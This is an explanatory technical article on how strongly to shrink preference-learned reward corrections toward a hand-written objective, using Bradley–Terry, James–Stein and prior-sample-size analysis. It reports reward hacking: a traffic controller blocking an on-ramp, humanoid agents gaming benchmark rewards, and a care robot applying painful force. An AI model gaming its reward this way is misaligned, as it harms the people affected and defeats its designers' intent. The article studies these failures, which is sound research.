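# How tightly to anchor learned preferences to a hand-specified objective

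## What does it mean to anchor learned preferences to a written objective?

Designers of AI systems have two main ways to set a system's goal. They can write a formula or a list of rules that scores whatever the system does, or they can show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function to the answers. Some systems combine the two by starting with a written objective and learning a correction that adjusts it where people's choices disagree with it. Anchoring means holding the corrected objective, or the behaviour that results from it, close to a fixed starting point. A tight anchor stops noise in the human judgements from affecting the system, but it can also preserve the designer's mistakes.

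Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to collect more of it. A reward function assigns the reward. A policy is the system's rule for how likely it is to choose each possible action or output in a given situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The base objective, r0, is the reward function or set of rules that people wrote by hand. Researchers also call it a proxy reward or a prior reward.

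### Why written objectives go wrong

Writing an objective takes no preference data. An engineer who knows the task can usually write a sensible one, colleagues can read and criticise it, and it gives the same behaviour the same score every time. A written objective can also make training feasible. A reward given only for success, such as finishing a robot task, gives a policy almost nothing to learn from early in training, so designers add terms for partial progress. Those terms can make the objective easier to learn from but less faithful to what the designer wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats this tradeoff as the central difficulty of reward design.

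A written objective for driving has to balance many concerns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car among the things it may have to weigh. Passengers, regulators and nearby residents would weigh them differently, and the team found no research on how to measure whether a formula serves these groups well. The paper also reviews 19 publications on training driving systems by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the formula rewarded rules of thumb for good driving alongside, or instead of, good outcomes. One formula penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

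One of the four environments with flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is a traffic simulation. A controller steers a small fleet of autonomous cars among simulated human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The designer wants short commutes and writes down mean speed as the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how the policy that maximises this reward uses the autonomous cars to block the on-ramp. Nobody can merge, so the highway traffic keeps its top speed. The people stuck on the ramp cannot finish their commutes, but their stationary cars lower the mean speed by less than merging would.

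This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in use while doing badly on the true one. Better optimisation does not prevent it. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents in their environments often earned more written reward but less true reward than weaker agents.

Mean speed was still a reasonable objective to write down. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that, under a policy that imitates ordinary human driving, higher mean speed correlates with shorter commutes, as expected. They argue that designers generally choose a reward that tracks the goal within the range of behaviour they imagine, and that the correlation breaks when the optimiser leaves that range. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already drawn a statistical conclusion from the same observation in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat a written reward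 as evidence about what the designer wants, given with particular training scenarios in mind. On that view r0 is informative but fallible, and one can ask how much weight it deserves against other evidence.

Language models now write and revise many reward functions, often better than people do, but the benchmark scores used to grade the results are also written objectives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested several such automated methods. On two tasks that ask a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the study's only two human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The evidence doesn't depend only on this small number of raters, because two policies that the researchers scripted by hand reached comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. In a care simulation, a robot scored well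 at scratching a patient's itch even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Learning from comparisons

The other source of evidence is what people choose. A preference comparison is one human judgement that one of two outputs or behaviours is better. To turn such judgements into rewards, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each output has a single numerical reward r and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

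P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training fits the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every output changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

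*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are transitive and that one number per output captures them, and notes that real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of rewards reproduces this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair instead of 70/30. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of rewards fits, training settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So whoever selects the pairs also influences which errors remain.

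Even where the model holds, comparisons are expensive and each gives little information, just a single yes or no. The rewards learned from them therefore contain random error, and optimisation favours outputs whose rewards are too high. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment that shows this effect. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the reward models. Its scores on both rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the one used in training stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert considers such over-optimisation unavoidable with learned rewards.

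### The written objective plus a correction

Let r be the true objective, the one nobody can observe directly. Define the specification error Δ as the difference between the true objective and the written one, Δ = r − r0. Then

r = r0 + Δ

holds for any r and any r0, because it only rearranges the definition. If r0 rewards mean speed and the true objective is short commutes, Δ is whatever must be added to the one to get the other, however large or intricate that is. The learned correction, δ, is an estimate of Δ. The objective in use is r0 + δ, and it equals the true objective exactly when δ = Δ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accordingly introduce their own version of the sum as holding "without loss of generality".

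Any scoring function f can be written as r0 + δ by setting δ = f − r0, whatever r0 is, so this decomposition is no evidence that the written objective r0 is good. If δ can be any function, r0 has no influence on the result, because the f that best fits the comparisons can be reached from a careful r0 or an absurd one. An unrestricted δ could also take any value on outputs that nobody has compared, so r0 gives no guidance there either. A real neural network is never quite this unrestricted, and r0 may influence what it learns, but then the training procedure is restricting δ in a way that nobody chose.

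The decomposition assumes something about r0 only once a designer limits δ. Keeping δ small everywhere assumes that r0 is nearly right everywhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead assume that r0 is wrong on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next), mostly by rewarding them too much, even if it leads to terrible behaviour. Their method pulls δ toward zero on both behaviours in a pair when r0 already ranks the pair as people do. When r0 ranks a pair wrongly, the method pulls δ toward zero only on the behaviour that people preferred, so the easiest correction is to lower the reward of the other one.

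Any such restriction can be false. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions of a good proxy that require the written and true rewards to differ by at most a constant, because they found that in many realistic cases the two are arbitrarily far apart in certain states.

We can describe the effect of a restriction precisely using bias, variance and mean squared error. If we repeated the data collection many times with new people and computed an estimate each time, the bias would be the average estimate minus the true value. This is the systematic part of the error. The variance, which is the random part, would be the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, and it always equals the squared bias plus the variance. For example, if the true value is 2 and the estimate is equally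 likely to be 2 or 4, the bias is 1, the variance is 1 and the mean squared error is 2.

Shrinkage means moving an estimate from where the data put it toward a value chosen beforehand. The shrinkage factor B is the fraction of the distance moved:

shrunk estimate = (1 − B) × estimate from the data + B × chosen value

The natural value to shrink the correction δ toward is zero, which returns the objective in use to r0. A shrinkage factor of 0 leaves the estimate from the data unchanged, and a factor of 1 ignores the data. Factors in between reduce variance but add bias unless r0 is exactly right.

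### Two places to put the anchor

This kind of shrinkage restrains the estimate of the objective. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots that learn from preferences. They assume that the true reward follows a bell curve around r0, so that small corrections are more likely than large ones, and derive a penalty on the squared size of δ. In their experiments, they replaced the penalty with a bound by having the network's last layer squeeze δ into the range from −1 to 1, whatever the comparisons contain. They also rescaled r0 to a matching magnitude. Otherwise the bound's effect would depend on the scale of r0, since a correction of at most 1 can overturn a reward that varies by 0.1 but hardly affects one that varies by 100.

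An anchor can instead restrain behaviour. The designer picks a reference policy, πref, which is the policy that the trained one should stay close to, and subtracts a cost for departing from it. Training then maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

where π is the policy in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y) / πref(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The coefficient β sets the price. For language models the reference policy is most often the model as it stood after learning to follow instructions, and Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback as of 2026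 use a KL penalty of this sort.

Anchoring δ keeps the reward function close to r0, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. If the traffic designer collects some preference comparisons but anchors δ very tightly, the objective stays close to mean speed and the cars keep blocking the ramp. If the designer instead leaves δ free and sets a very high β, with ordinary human driving as the reference policy, the cars drive much as people do. The ramp then stays open, but commutes hardly improve, whatever the reward function contains. The KL penalty contains no term for r0, so it ties the system to the written objective only if the reference policy already reflects that objective, for instance because someone trained it on r0. A designer can use both anchors at once, but must then choose a strength for each.

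### Six votes out of twenty

For example, suppose a single prompt has two answers, A and B. The base objective gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of people prefer A. Twenty people then compare the answers independently, once each, and only 6 choose A.

The prediction was 14 or 15 votes for A. If the true share were 73%, a count of 6 or fewer would occur about once in 14,000 tries, so r0 almost certainly has this gap wrong. The size of the error is much less clear. An evenly split population would produce 6 or fewer votes for A about 6% of the time, so the comparisons do not firmly establish even that most people prefer B. The comparisons alone give a gap of −0.85, the value at which the model predicts 30% for A. Using that value would correct the written gap of 1 by −1.85.

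The system still has to use some value for the gap between A and B. With a shrinkage factor of 1, it keeps the gap of +1 and favours A. With a factor of 0, it adopts −0.85 and favours B. The preference flips at a factor of about 0.46, so which answer the system favours depends on the strength of the anchor. Choosing that strength means deciding how many comparisons the written objective should count for, and r0 and these twenty votes don't determine that number.

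## Why can pulling an estimate toward a guess reduce its error?

Votes measure what people prefer, and pulling an estimate based on them toward r0, a designer's guess, can reduce its error because an estimate that is right on average may still be far off on any one occasion. This pull, called shrinkage, trades some of the random error for bias. For a single quantity, this lowers the expected error only if the guess is good enough. For three or more quantities at once, a rule from the 1950s and 1960s lowers the total expected error however bad the guess is, although the total is not always what a designer should care about.

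### A single reward gap

Take the reward gap between answers A and B again. The comparisons supply a raw correction, which equals the specification error Δ plus noise. Suppose the noise averages zero and has variance s². Shrinking the raw correction toward zero by a factor B gives

δ = (1 − B) × (Δ + noise)

Subtracting Δ leaves an error of (1 − B) × noise − BΔ. When we square this and average over many repetitions of the data collection, the cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero. What remains is

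mean squared error = (1 − B)²s² + B²Δ²

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. The error is s² when B = 0, which uses only the raw data, and Δ² when B = 1, which uses only r0. A rigid base objective therefore has a lower error than the raw data only when Δ² is below s².

Even a bad guess can have a smaller error than a measurement if the measurement is noisy enough. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, considers someone who always guesses 1,244 for a quantity whose true value is 20. The squared error of that guess is about 1.5 million. A single measurement with a standard deviation of 30 has a far smaller mean squared error than the guess, but one with a standard deviation of 2,000 has a larger one, 4 million.

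Partial shrinkage can beat both extremes. Starting from B = 0, a small increase in B lowers the variance in proportion to B but raises the squared bias only in proportion to B², so the first bit of shrinkage always helps. The derivative of the error is −2(1 − B)s² + 2BΔ², and setting it to zero gives

best B = s² / (s² + Δ²)

The error at the best B is s²Δ² / (s² + Δ²), which is below both s² and Δ². If Δ² equals s², the best B is one half, which halves the error. If Δ is three times the standard deviation of the noise, the best B is 0.1, which reduces the error by only 10%. B doesn't have to be exact, since any value between zero and twice the best B gives a lower error than the raw data.

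If about 30% of people really prefer A, the gap estimated from the twenty votes has a variance of roughly 1 / (20 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 0.24, and a standard deviation of 0.49. So r0's gap of 1 would have less error on average than that estimate only if the true gap lay between about 0.5 and 1.5. The estimate from the votes is −0.85.

The best B depends on Δ, the quantity that the designer is trying to estimate. Rasmusen calls the resulting rule an oracle estimator, because only an oracle would know Δ. The designer could instead estimate the denominator of B. The square of the raw correction averages s² + Δ², so B could be set to s² divided by that square. With a single quantity, this fails badly. If the raw correction is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, B is 100, and the shrunk correction lands almost ten standard deviations on the other side of r0. Raw corrections near zero are common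 enough to make the mean squared error infinite.

### Three or more gaps

The denominator can be estimated much better from several quantities than from one. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) started this line of work, and James and Stein published a simple formula in 1961. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) states the formula for any initial guess, so the guess can be r0.

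Suppose there are k gaps with specification errors Δ1 to Δk. Each has its own raw correction, with independent, normally distributed noise of the same known variance. If we measure everything in units of the noise's standard deviation, that variance is 1. Let S be the sum of the squares of the k raw corrections. The James–Stein estimator is

δi = (1 − (k − 2)/S) × raw correction i

It applies one shrinkage factor, B = (k − 2)/S, to every gap. S measures how far the data as a whole lie from r0, so B is large when the comparisons roughly agree with r0 and close to zero when they disagree strongly. Because S is a sum of k squares, it is much less likely than a single square to be tiny by chance.

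For k of 3 or more, the total expected squared error obeys

total error ≤ k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + ΣΔ²)

where ΣΔ² is the sum of the squared specification errors. The raw data have a total error of k. Since the fraction is positive for every possible set of specification errors, the James–Stein estimator always has the lower total.

To prove this, let gi = (k − 2) × raw correction i / S be the pull on gap i, so that the remaining error is noise i − gi. The total squared error is the sum of the squared noises, plus the sum of the squared pulls, minus twice the sum of noise i × gi. The first sum averages k, and the second is (k − 2)²/S. By Stein's lemma, a fact about the normal distribution, noise i × gi has the same average as the rate at which gi changes with raw correction i. Added over all the gaps, these rates come to (k − 2) × (k/S − 2/S), which is also (k − 2)²/S. The average total squared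 error is therefore k minus the average of (k − 2)²/S.

The proof also shows why there must be at least three gaps. A larger raw correction directly increases its own pull, which adds k/S over all the gaps, but it also increases S, which weakens every pull and subtracts 2/S. With two gaps, these effects cancel and the formula leaves the data unchanged. With three or more, the first effect is larger.

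The guarantee holds for any guess, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which guess is used. The table gives total errors for ten gaps when r0 is wrong by the same amount on each.

| Specification error on each gap, in noise standard deviations | Raw data | r0 alone | James–Stein, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 9.3 |
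| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

A perfect r0 would remove four fifths of the error. An r0 that is wrong by ten standard deviations everywhere would still remove a little, though less than 1%, because the data lie so far from it that B falls almost to zero. A designer who trusted that r0 completely would have 100 times the error of the raw data.

When S is below k − 2, B exceeds 1 and the correction points the opposite way from the data. Capping B at 1 prevents this and further lowers the total error for every possible set of specification errors.

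### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players from the 1970 season. They used each player's batting average (the share of his official attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts to predict his average for the rest of the season. They transformed the 18 averages so that each had a noise variance close to 1. They had no separate guess for each player, so they shrank each transformed average toward the mean of all 18. Because that mean comes from the same data, the constant in the formula changes from k − 2 to k − 3.

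The formula gave a B of 0.791. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages, close to the 18 that theory predicts, and 5.01 for the shrunk ones. Thurman Munson, for example, hit .178 at first, shrinkage raised the prediction for him to .244, and he hit .316 afterwards.

Shrinkage made the prediction worse for three players. One was Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter whom Efron and Morris had included to test the method on an extreme case. He hit .400 at first, shrinkage lowered the prediction to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Shrinkage made his prediction only slightly worse, but the group average didn't reflect his record from earlier years.

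The example is favourable because major-league players have similar abilities, so their average is a good guess for most of them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used James–Stein shrinkage to pull probability forecasts toward the average for a cluster of related questions, but this did not meaningfully improve their Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes). Versions that allowed for unequal noise or worked with log-odds did no better. Those forecasts may not meet the theorem's assumptions, but even where the theorem applies, the gain can be too small to notice.

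A separate guess for each quantity can contain information that a group average lacks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that shrinks each forecast toward a prior for that question, when one is available. Anchoring to r0 works the same way, because r0 supplies a separate gap for each pair of answers.

Shrinking toward r0 also avoids an oddity that Vassend, Sober and Fitelson describe in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. Shrinking Clemente's early success rate of .400 toward the group's .265 lowers the estimate of his ability. But a statistician could equally record his failure rate, .600, alongside the other players' success rates. Shrinking .600 toward .265 lowers his estimated failure rate, which raises the estimate of his ability, and the theorem covers both procedures. Reward gaps have the same ambiguity,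 because the gap of A over B is the negative of the gap of B over A, so an average over many gaps would depend on which answer the designer listed first in each pair. But swapping the answers also reverses the sign of r0's gap, so shrinking toward r0 gives the same result either way.

### Is the total the right thing to minimise?

The theorem concerns the sum of the squared errors, so an individual estimate can get worse. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for a single component can reach about k/4 times that of the raw estimate. For example, suppose r0 is exactly right about 99 gaps and wrong about one by 10 noise standard deviations. That error adds 100 to an S that would otherwise average 100, so B is about one half. Shrinkage then moves the estimate of the bad gap about 5 standard deviations away from its true value, which makes its squared error roughly 25 instead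 of 1. The total still falls from 100 to about 50, because the other 99 estimates improve.

Shrinkage worsens the estimate where r0 is most wrong, which is where the designer most needs the correction. Efron and Morris also propose limiting how far shrinkage can move any single estimate.

Whether it makes sense to pool unrelated quantities depends on how the estimates will be used. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, Efron (2019) describes a simulation of 1,500 quantities in which a more flexible form of pooling cuts the average squared error by more than 40%. He notes that even if some of the quantities were traffic accidents and others flood claims, the reduction could still be meaningful to an insurer planning next year's rates. But someone drawing conclusions about one particular quantity would not want to mix accidents with floods.

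Vassend and colleagues use this to argue that the evidence alone does not settle which estimate to use, because the answer also depends on the person's goals. They imagine two people with the same evidence about the same three problems. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the smallest total error, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each problem for its own sake. She should shrink her estimates because of Stein's result, which gives him no reason to shrink his. Vassend and colleagues make an exception when shrinkage leaves every individual risk about the same or lower, in which case they think everyone ought to shrink.

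For rewards, the one-gap formula shows roughly when that exception applies. A fixed B of one half lowers the error of every gap whose specification error is below about 1.7 noise standard deviations, and raises it for the rest. If the designer has good reason to think that every gap is below that threshold, they can expect this B to lower the total error without raising the error of any single gap.

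Otherwise, a plain sum is hard to defend as a measure of error in values. It counts a mistake about an answer's tone the same as an equally large mistake about whether the answer is dangerous. Vassend and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Brown showing that Stein's result survives many unequal weightings, but Brown did not supply estimators for them. The sum also combines errors across people. If each component is the preference of a different group of users, the group that disagrees most with r0 bears most of the bias, even though the total error falls. A designer can reasonably accept that trade for thousands of small stylistic judgements. But when the components differ greatly in importance or belong to different people, Mr. One-at-a-Timer has the better case.

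Vassend and colleagues also describe a Bayesian objection to pooling. If someone thinks several quantities are unrelated, learning about one should not change their estimate of another, whatever the effect on the total error. This objection is strong for pooling batting averages with flood claims. It is weaker for r0, because the same designer usually wrote all of its parts, so finding large errors in some of them is a reason to trust the others less.

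The target must also stay reasonably stable when the data change. Vassend and colleagues cite a result that some ways of choosing a target from the data do worse than no shrinkage. An r0 written before anyone collects comparisons meets this condition. A designer who rewrites r0 to fit the comparisons, and then shrinks an estimate from the same comparisons toward it, loses the guarantee.

### What happens when an optimiser uses the estimates

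Even a suitably weighted average of squared errors leaves out the effect of selection. It counts the errors of all the options, but an optimiser acts on the option with the highest score. An option can score highest because it is good or because its error is large and positive. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this selection makes the winner's estimate too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased beforehand.

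When options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average by the expected maximum of those errors. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this as 0.85 standard deviations for 3 options, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one can then win by being better rather than by having a lucky error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that for three options it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

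A post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best available choice, even if that estimate is inflated. Shrinkage can correct the estimate without changing the choice. If a designer shrinks every estimate by the same factor toward the same constant, the ranking stays the same.

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this for 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50. The top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. Shrinking all the estimates by 20% toward zero removed the bias, but the same charity came top. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisier ones then need more shrinkage.

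Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, also found that shrinking improved estimates but not decisions. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In separate runs, shrinking the winners' measured advantages brought their average to within 0.6 points of the held-out average. Without shrinking, the difference was 5.0 points with 16 questions. But over whole runs, none of the acceptance rules they tested, including one that used shrunk estimates, beat accepting the top scorer.

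Shrinkage toward r0 is different because r0 gives different options different scores. Suppose the data give A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2.5, while r0 gives A 0 and B 2. With a shrinkage factor of one half, A gets 1.5 and B gets 2.25, so the optimiser chooses B instead of A. In general, the choice flips when r0 ranks the two options in the opposite order from the data and the gap between its scores, multiplied by the shrinkage factor, exceeds the data's gap multiplied by one minus that factor.

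Pulling the estimate toward r0 can improve decisions as well as estimates. Suppose there are 100 options, and their true rewards, r0's errors and the noise in the data all vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. An optimiser that uses only the data obtains an average true reward of 1.77, and so does one that uses only r0. With a shrinkage factor of one half, the average rises to 2.05, compared with 2.51 under perfect information. Combining the two helps because their errors are independent, so fewer options are overrated by both than by either one alone.

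The optimiser's curse still applies at a factor of 1, because the optimiser then selects for errors in r0. The score only has to be too high somewhere, even if it contains no random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a noise-free example in which a misspecified model is accurate on its data. The treatment that the model rates best has a predicted outcome comparable to the best achievable one, but its real outcome is zero.

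The most dangerous errors may barely affect the average. In the traffic example, blocking the on-ramp is one strategy among many. Suppose r0 correctly rates 999,999 options as equally good, but rates one more option 10 points above them when it is really 90 points below. The data give an unbiased estimate for every option, with a noise variance of 1.

The average of Δ² is 100² divided by a million, or 0.01, so the B that minimises the average squared error is 1 / (1 + 0.01), about 0.99. At that setting the bad option, the worst of the million, scores about 9 points above the others, so the optimiser chooses it. Any B below about 0.9 would avoid this, but lowering B from 0.99 to 0.9 nearly doubles the average squared error. A designer who tuned B to minimise that error would therefore keep it at about 0.99.

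## How many preference comparisons is the written objective worth?

The best shrinkage factor depends on the specification error Δ, which the designer doesn't know. But a designer can often roughly estimate the typical size of such errors, which is enough to decide how many comparisons r0 should count for. If written reward gaps are typically off by τ, r0's gap is worth at least 4/τ² comparisons. More data gradually outweighs it, provided the comparisons are right on average. If people's choices share a systematic error, the written objective should keep some weight no matter how many comparisons are collected.

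### Turning doubt about r0 into a penalty

In the earlier example, r0 gives answer A a reward 1 higher than answer B's. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the designer describes the true gap by a normal distribution centred on 1 with standard deviation τ. This distribution is called a prior. With τ = 0.5, the designer is about 95% sure that the true gap lies between 0 and 2, or equivalently that between 50% and 88% of people prefer A.

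Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible gap by the probability of the observed votes if that gap were true. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. The votes contribute the preference loss, which is the quantity that ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises. The normal distribution contributes δ²/(2τ²) plus a constant. The most probable correction δ therefore minimises

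preference loss + δ²/(2τ²)

where the loss is a sum over all the comparisons. A small τ makes the penalty steep, so corrections need more evidence.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes the same equivalence between a normal prior and a squared penalty. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, tested whether several priors for rating sports teams met four criteria, including that swapping two teams' labels should change nothing. Independent normal distributions met all four. A prior centred on r0 deliberately gives up that symmetry because r0 contains information about which answer is better.

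Let n be the number of votes, p̂ the share of them for A, and d the estimated gap. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

n(p̂ − σ(d)) = (d − 1)/τ²

The left side is the number of votes for A beyond what a gap of d predicts. The right side is the pull toward r0, which grows as d moves away from r0's gap of 1.

In the example, 6 of 20 people chose A. With τ = 0.5, the solution is exactly d = 0, because 20 × (0.3 − 0.5) and (0 − 1)/0.25 both equal −4. The votes cancel the written preference for A but don't establish a preference for B. The gap still has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a designer who must choose between them should collect more votes. With 200 votes in the same proportion, the estimate is about −0.69, compared with −0.85 without an anchor.

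| τ | 20 votes | 200 votes | 2,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −0.80 | −0.84 |
| No anchor | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

With 20 votes, the choice of τ decides which answer the system favours. With 2,000 it hardly matters.

The penalty also keeps the estimate finite when the vote is unanimous. If all 20 people choose A, a larger gap always fits the votes better, so the unanchored estimate is infinite. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces this failure to an implicit assumption that enormous gaps are as plausible as moderate ones. With τ = 0.5, the anchored estimate for the same votes is 1.74.

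### Counting the prior in votes

To express the prior as a number of comparisons, we need to know how much one comparison reveals about the gap. The standard measure is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the fit gets worse as the gap moves away from its best value. For one comparison it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer A. It is largest, at 1/4, when people are evenly split. The prior contributes 1/τ² on the same scale, so

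worth of r0's gap = 1 / (τ² × p(1 − p)), which is at least 4/τ²

With τ = 0.5, r0's gap between two answers is worth 16 comparisons if people are evenly split, 19 if they split 30 to 70, about 44 if nine in ten agree and about 400 if 99 in 100 agree. When nearly everyone rejects an answer, one more rejection hardly shows whether it is bad or terrible. Comparisons therefore rank similar answers well but give a poor measure of how much worse a disastrous answer is. Weighing a policy's frequent small gains against a rare disaster requires that measure, and it is the one r0 dominates for longest as comparisons accumulate.

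Statisticians call this number the effective sample size of a prior. They use it in clinical trials, where results from earlier patients can replace part of a new control group. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) reviews the simple cases. For yes-or-no data, a beta prior, a common choice, acts exactly like a set of earlier observations, so its effective sample size is the number of observations in that set.

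A designer can build the anchor the same way, by adding fictitious votes. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* interprets its prior as two extra games for each player, one won and one lost. For r0, the fictitious votes should split 73 to 27 in favour of A, as r0's gap predicts. Adding about 17 of them to the real result of 6 votes out of 20 for A produces a tie. That number is close to the 16 comparisons that the formula gives for evenly split opinion.

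The prior isn't worth a fixed number of comparisons, because the information in a vote depends on the gap. Neuenschwander and colleagues average the ratio over the prior distribution of gaps, which gives about 22 comparisons here. They prefer this definition because after N new observations, the expected total is the prior's worth plus N. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) argues instead for using the observed data, which gives 19 when p = 0.3. The choice between these definitions matters much less than τ, since halving τ quadruples the prior's worth.

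If r0's gap is worth m comparisons and people have made n, the shrinkage factor is roughly m/(m + n). For a 30–70 split and τ = 0.5, the factor is about one half at 20 votes, 9% at 200 and 1% at 2,000. The designer's uncertainty about r0, τ, stays fixed as votes accumulate, so the prior eventually has almost no effect.

Only votes that bear on the same gap count toward n, and preference datasets often contain few of those. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) describes MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs of answers, with only four annotators per pair. With four votes and a prior worth 16, the shrinkage factor is 0.8. A large correction usually has to come from a pattern across many pairs, such as a preference for a certain tone, in which case n is the number of comparisons that bear on that pattern.

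### An anchor that never loosens

This analysis assumes that the preference loss is a sum. Training software often uses the average loss per comparison instead, which makes no difference without a penalty. If the programmer averages the loss but leaves δ²/(2τ²) as it is, the equation for the estimated gap becomes

p̂ − σ(d) = (d − 1)/τ²

The estimated gap no longer depends on the number of votes. With τ = 0.5 and 30% of votes for A, it is about 0.90 whether 20 people voted or 20 million, so the system would keep predicting that 71% of people prefer A. In effect, the prior is now worth at least 16 comparisons for every comparison that people make.

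Dividing the penalty by n fixes this. A designer who tunes the penalty by trial and error on averaged losses faces the same issue, because a coefficient that suits 1,000 comparisons is ten times too strong for 10,000. Cao and colleagues write their objective as an average loss plus the squared size of δ, with no factor for the amount of data. Their experiments avoid the problem because they bound δ instead of penalizing it.

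### Comparisons that share an error

So far, the only error in the comparisons has been random noise, which averages out. Suppose instead that people's choices are also off in a way that they share, for example because most of them are impressed by confident wording. The gap estimated from the votes is then the true gap, plus noise with variance s², plus a shared error. Let the shared error average zero across the gaps in question, have variance ω² and be independent of the errors in r0. The rule for the best shrinkage factor keeps its earlier form, with s² + ω² as the error of the data and τ² as the error of r0:

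best B = (s² + ω²) / (s² + ω² + τ²)

More votes reduce s² but leave ω² untouched. As the votes accumulate, the best B falls toward

ω² / (ω² + τ²)

and never goes below it. If ω and τ are equal, the written objective should keep half the weight forever. If ω is half of τ, it should keep a fifth.

With τ = ω = 0.5 and unlimited votes splitting 30 to 70, the best estimate of the gap is 0.08, which very slightly favours A. Without the shared error, 21 such votes would be enough to favour B. In this example, once ω exceeds about 0.92τ, no number of votes in that proportion should make the system prefer B. The shared error also limits how much information the votes can provide. With ω = 0.5 and opinion near an even split, a million votes carry as much information as 16 unbiased ones.

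The same formula appears in a dispute among political scientists about experiments and observational studies. Achen's *RCTs versus Observational Research* describes an argument by Gerber, Green and Kaplan that an observational study, in which researchers don't control who receives a treatment, has a bias of unknown size. If the uncertainty about that bias has no limit, the study deserves no weight, however large its sample. Likewise, a designer who believed that labels could be wrong by any amount would have to ignore them.

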